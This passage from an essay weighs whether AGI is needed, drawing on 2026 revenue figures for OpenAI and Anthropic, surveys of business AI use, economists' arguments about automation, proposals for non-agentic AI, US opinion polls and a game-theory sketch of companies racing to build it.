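| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | Unaudited; from an unnamed person and later the finance chief |
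| OpenAI, November 2026, annualised | $50 billion | Unaudited; from unnamed people |

The unnamed person's figure comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which warns that the two companies have counted revenue differently. The annualised figure is partly a forecast because it adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The figure had hardly changed in two months and was nearly 20 percent below what the company had expected. People familiar with the matter blamed a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2.

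Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend heavily on which businesses are surveyed. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its business. The US Census Bureau, whose survey includes many small firms, got a much lower figure. In mid-2025, about 9 percent of firms said they used AI to produce goods or services. When the Bureau later asked about use in any business function, roughly a fifth said yes.

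In the McKinsey survey, 40 percent of respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of all respondents who credited AI with any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Only about 6 percent reported a large effect. By contrast, 80 percent of individual workers said AI had made them more productive.

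All this is good evidence that customers want breadth. One subscription covers letters, spreadsheets and recipes, and customers evidently prefer that to finding a separate program for each. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because a coding agent could build it. A general model can therefore replace special-purpose software by writing it on demand.

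The breadth is easy to exaggerate, however. Anthropic owes much of its growth to a single product for programmers, and five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also launched a cheaper model for repetitive work such as processing invoices. Customers also do not yet pay what the service costs. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the quarter when it took in $10 billion, and more than nine in ten ChatGPT users pay nothing.

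Above all, these customers are buying machines that fall short of human level by most definitions, so whatever they successfully use them for does not require AGI. Evidence that they need AGI would have to come from work they want done that present models and people together cannot do. The flat profit figure may be such evidence, because a machine that could do whole jobs might raise profits where one that helps with parts of them does not. Tinkoff and colleagues instead blame companies for adding AI to old ways of working without redesigning them. If this explanation is right, those companies need better managers more than they need AGI. It is plausible, although McKinsey sells advice on exactly this kind of redesign.

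### Why researchers want to build it

In August 2018, the Prague company GoodAI held a conference on human-level AI and asked five experts why anyone should bother to create it. Futurism's *Why Should We Bother Building Human-Level AI?* records their answers. Ben Goertzel called AI a great intellectual challenge with more potential for good than any other invention except superhuman AI. Tomas Mikolov, then at Facebook, hoped it would make life more efficient and guide humanity. Kenneth Stanley and Ryota Kanai wanted it to help us understand ourselves better, and Pavel Kordik said "To create a singularity, perhaps", meaning runaway technological progress. None of the five named a task that only a human-level machine could do, though the organisers had asked for quick answers.

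Researchers who study the mind could use human-level AI to test theories of how memory, language and planning work together, which are hard to test on a program that has only one of these abilities. But we can learn about our own minds from a machine only if it works somewhat as they do, and developers built today's most capable models without trying to copy human thought. Psychologists can also learn a lot from modest computer models of single abilities. Van Rooij and colleagues, who think human-level AI is out of reach, want to keep AI as a tool for developing theories of the mind.

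Full generality matters more in the argument from economic growth. In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that growth may depend less on what we do well than on what is essential but hard to improve. If machines make everything cheap except one essential kind of human work, that work limits the whole economy, just as the remaining staff limited the research company. Removing the limit would take a machine able to do all of that work, because if it did only nearly all, the remainder would become the new limit. Energy, raw materials and slow experiments would still hold growth back, and so would physical work if the AGI could do only cognitive tasks.

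### Whether it is the wrong goal

Brynjolfsson accepts that human-like AI could bring great wealth, but worries about who would get it. He distinguishes automation, in which a machine replaces a worker, from augmentation, in which it lets the worker do something new. Augmentation can raise pay, since an employer pays more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel, and he says that median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820. People whom machines can replace lose bargaining power and, he fears, political influence. They could then be stuck in the "Turing Trap", dependent on whoever controls the machines and unable to improve their position.

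He also thinks automation creates less value. Suppose Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had unlimited pottery, tunics and bloodletting, but no antibiotics. Most of the value in a modern economy comes from things that did not exist then. Researchers are still drawn to automation because copying a human ability gives them a goal they know is achievable, and managers are drawn to it because wages are the largest cost in most companies.

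The Daedalus story is a weaker argument against AGI than against machines that only do existing jobs. Human-level machines in ancient Greece could have done research, and might have discovered antibiotics. Brynjolfsson writes "human-like" rather than "human-level", and says that an AGI in the literal sense would not be human-like.

Three other economists, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, replied in 2023 that automating one person's skill can augment somebody else. Satellite navigation replaced experienced taxi drivers' knowledge of a city's streets, which let many more people work as drivers. This is a good reason not to judge a machine by whether its designers meant to replace anyone. But such augmentation does not help workers if machines can do all paid work. People would then depend on redistribution, as pensioners do now. Pensioners manage fairly well in many countries because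 they vote, but Brynjolfsson fears that concentrating great wealth in a few hands would weaken everyone else's votes.

*Stop Treating ‘AGI’ as the North-star Goal of AI Research* lists six traps in setting research goals and argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse. In one, researchers use the promise of generality to put off deciding what a system is for and how to test it. In another, the field adopts goals because they attract money or attention rather than for their merit. The paper recommends several specific goals instead and, if the field must have a single one, "supporting and benefiting human beings".

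A defender of AGI can answer that people do not always know in advance which specific goals will prove useful. Bloomberg chose a sensible goal when it trained a model for finance, but GPT-4 did better on most of the tests. Benefiting human beings is also an even vaguer target than AGI. But the paper's proposal allows general methods if researchers justify them by what they achieve, which is close to requiring them to show what full generality adds.

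Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AGI is not a useful milestone. In their view, a technology changes the economy only as people find uses for it, reorganise their work around it and learn to trust it, which usually takes decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings around them. If they are right, the economy need not change suddenly when a laboratory builds an AGI, and waiting for that day distracts people from using the technology they already have. McKinsey's flat profit figure fits this account. The best reply is that an AGI, unlike an electric motor, could do some of the reorganising itself. A machine that learned a job on site, as a new employee does, would also require fewer changes to the office. Regulation, contracts and cautious managers would still delay its use.

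Others object to AGI's combination of abilities because they think it is dangerous. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, proposed a "Scientist AI" in 2025. It would build theories to explain data and answer questions with honest estimates of uncertainty, but would have no goals of its own and take no actions. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, argued the same year that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. He would allow systems with one or two of these but stop companies from building any with all three. Drexler's bounded services have a similar purpose.

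Such a system might be nearly as good as an AGI for curing a disease. Scientists could ask it for hypotheses and do the experiments themselves, losing time mostly on steps that were already slow. It would be much less useful to an office that wants work finished without supervision, and Gwern Branwen argues that companies with agents will often beat companies with tools. A customer could also turn an adviser into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and having a simple program carry out each answer. Bengio's and Aguirre's proposals therefore need laws or agreements that bind everyone, as Aguirre says.

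### What the public wants

Pollsters rarely ask whether people want human-level AI. They more often ask about AI in general or about machines far beyond human level. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (October 2026) reported a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers a poll with a margin of error of 2.5 points, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is about threats and safety rules. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study of voters just before the midterm elections. The table adds a 2025 survey by Aguirre's institute.

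| Source | People asked | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | US adults | Whether AI is developing "too fast", "too slow" or "about right" | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| CBS News | 2,051 US adults, 16–18 September 2026 | How fast AI should develop | Slow it down, but do not stop it |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US public, September 2026 | A possible threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
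| Mousicos | US voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | Over half opposed |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 | When to develop superhuman AI | 64% said never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable |

The institute's 64 percent includes both people who never want superhuman AI to exist and people who would accept a safe version, so it does not measure how many see no use for it. The institute also campaigns against such machines, and the answers it offered may have influenced the result. Still, the polls consistently show that Americans are uneasy about the pace of AI development. In the Associated Press poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI is developing too fast.

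The polls asked about danger and speed, so they don't show that people think AGI is useless or that nobody needs it. Someone may want a cure for her father's dementia and also fear the machine that could find it. Many of the people who want AI to slow down presumably use ChatGPT. But the polls are evidence against any claim that the public is demanding AGI.

### Competition

Companies may build a machine that few people ask for, because each fears that a rival will build it first. Suppose two companies can either pace themselves or race. The table gives invented scores for how well one company does.

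| | Rival paces itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company paces itself** | 3 | 1 |
| **Company races** | 4 | 2 |

The company scores one point more by racing, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons in the same way, so both race and score 2, although both would have scored 3 if both had held back. Under the test of need, each company's purpose is to avoid falling behind, and the best alternative to building the machine is an agreement to slow down. If both companies keep to the agreement, neither needs the machine for that purpose.

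The scores depend on how dangerous the companies think racing is. If a company believed that winning the race would probably end in disaster, its score of 4 might fall to 2.5. It would then do best to hold back as long as it was sure that its rival was doing the same. Outside inspection would matter a great deal because it would let each company check on the other.

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development of advanced models, and *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) links his call to concern about the harm AI could do. Leaders of other AI companies have also asked for time so that government regulation can catch up. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. It will let outside evaluators into the company, but expects the rest of Amodei's proposals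 to apply to the whole industry. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

A company gives up nothing by promising to slow down if everyone else does, as long as nobody expects the others to, so one can doubt how much the leaders mean it. Shareholder pressure does not fully explain Anthropic's position. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a founder-controlled company 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and commits Anthropic to developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The founders could slow down and survive a shareholder vote, but they could not stop customers from moving to OpenAI. Price cuts and discounts already reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, and a company with an outdated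 model would have to cut prices further.

Governments face the same problem. President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. The American public seems less worried about this. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

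The companies have also committed to spending more than their current sales can pay for. Anthropic's commitments, mostly for computing, total about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI's computing commitments total around $750 billion, or nearly 19 years of its revenue. Both therefore need far more sales, and a machine that could do whole jobs would give them something to sell. US employers pay more than $10 trillion a year in wages, so even a small part of that work would cover the commitments.
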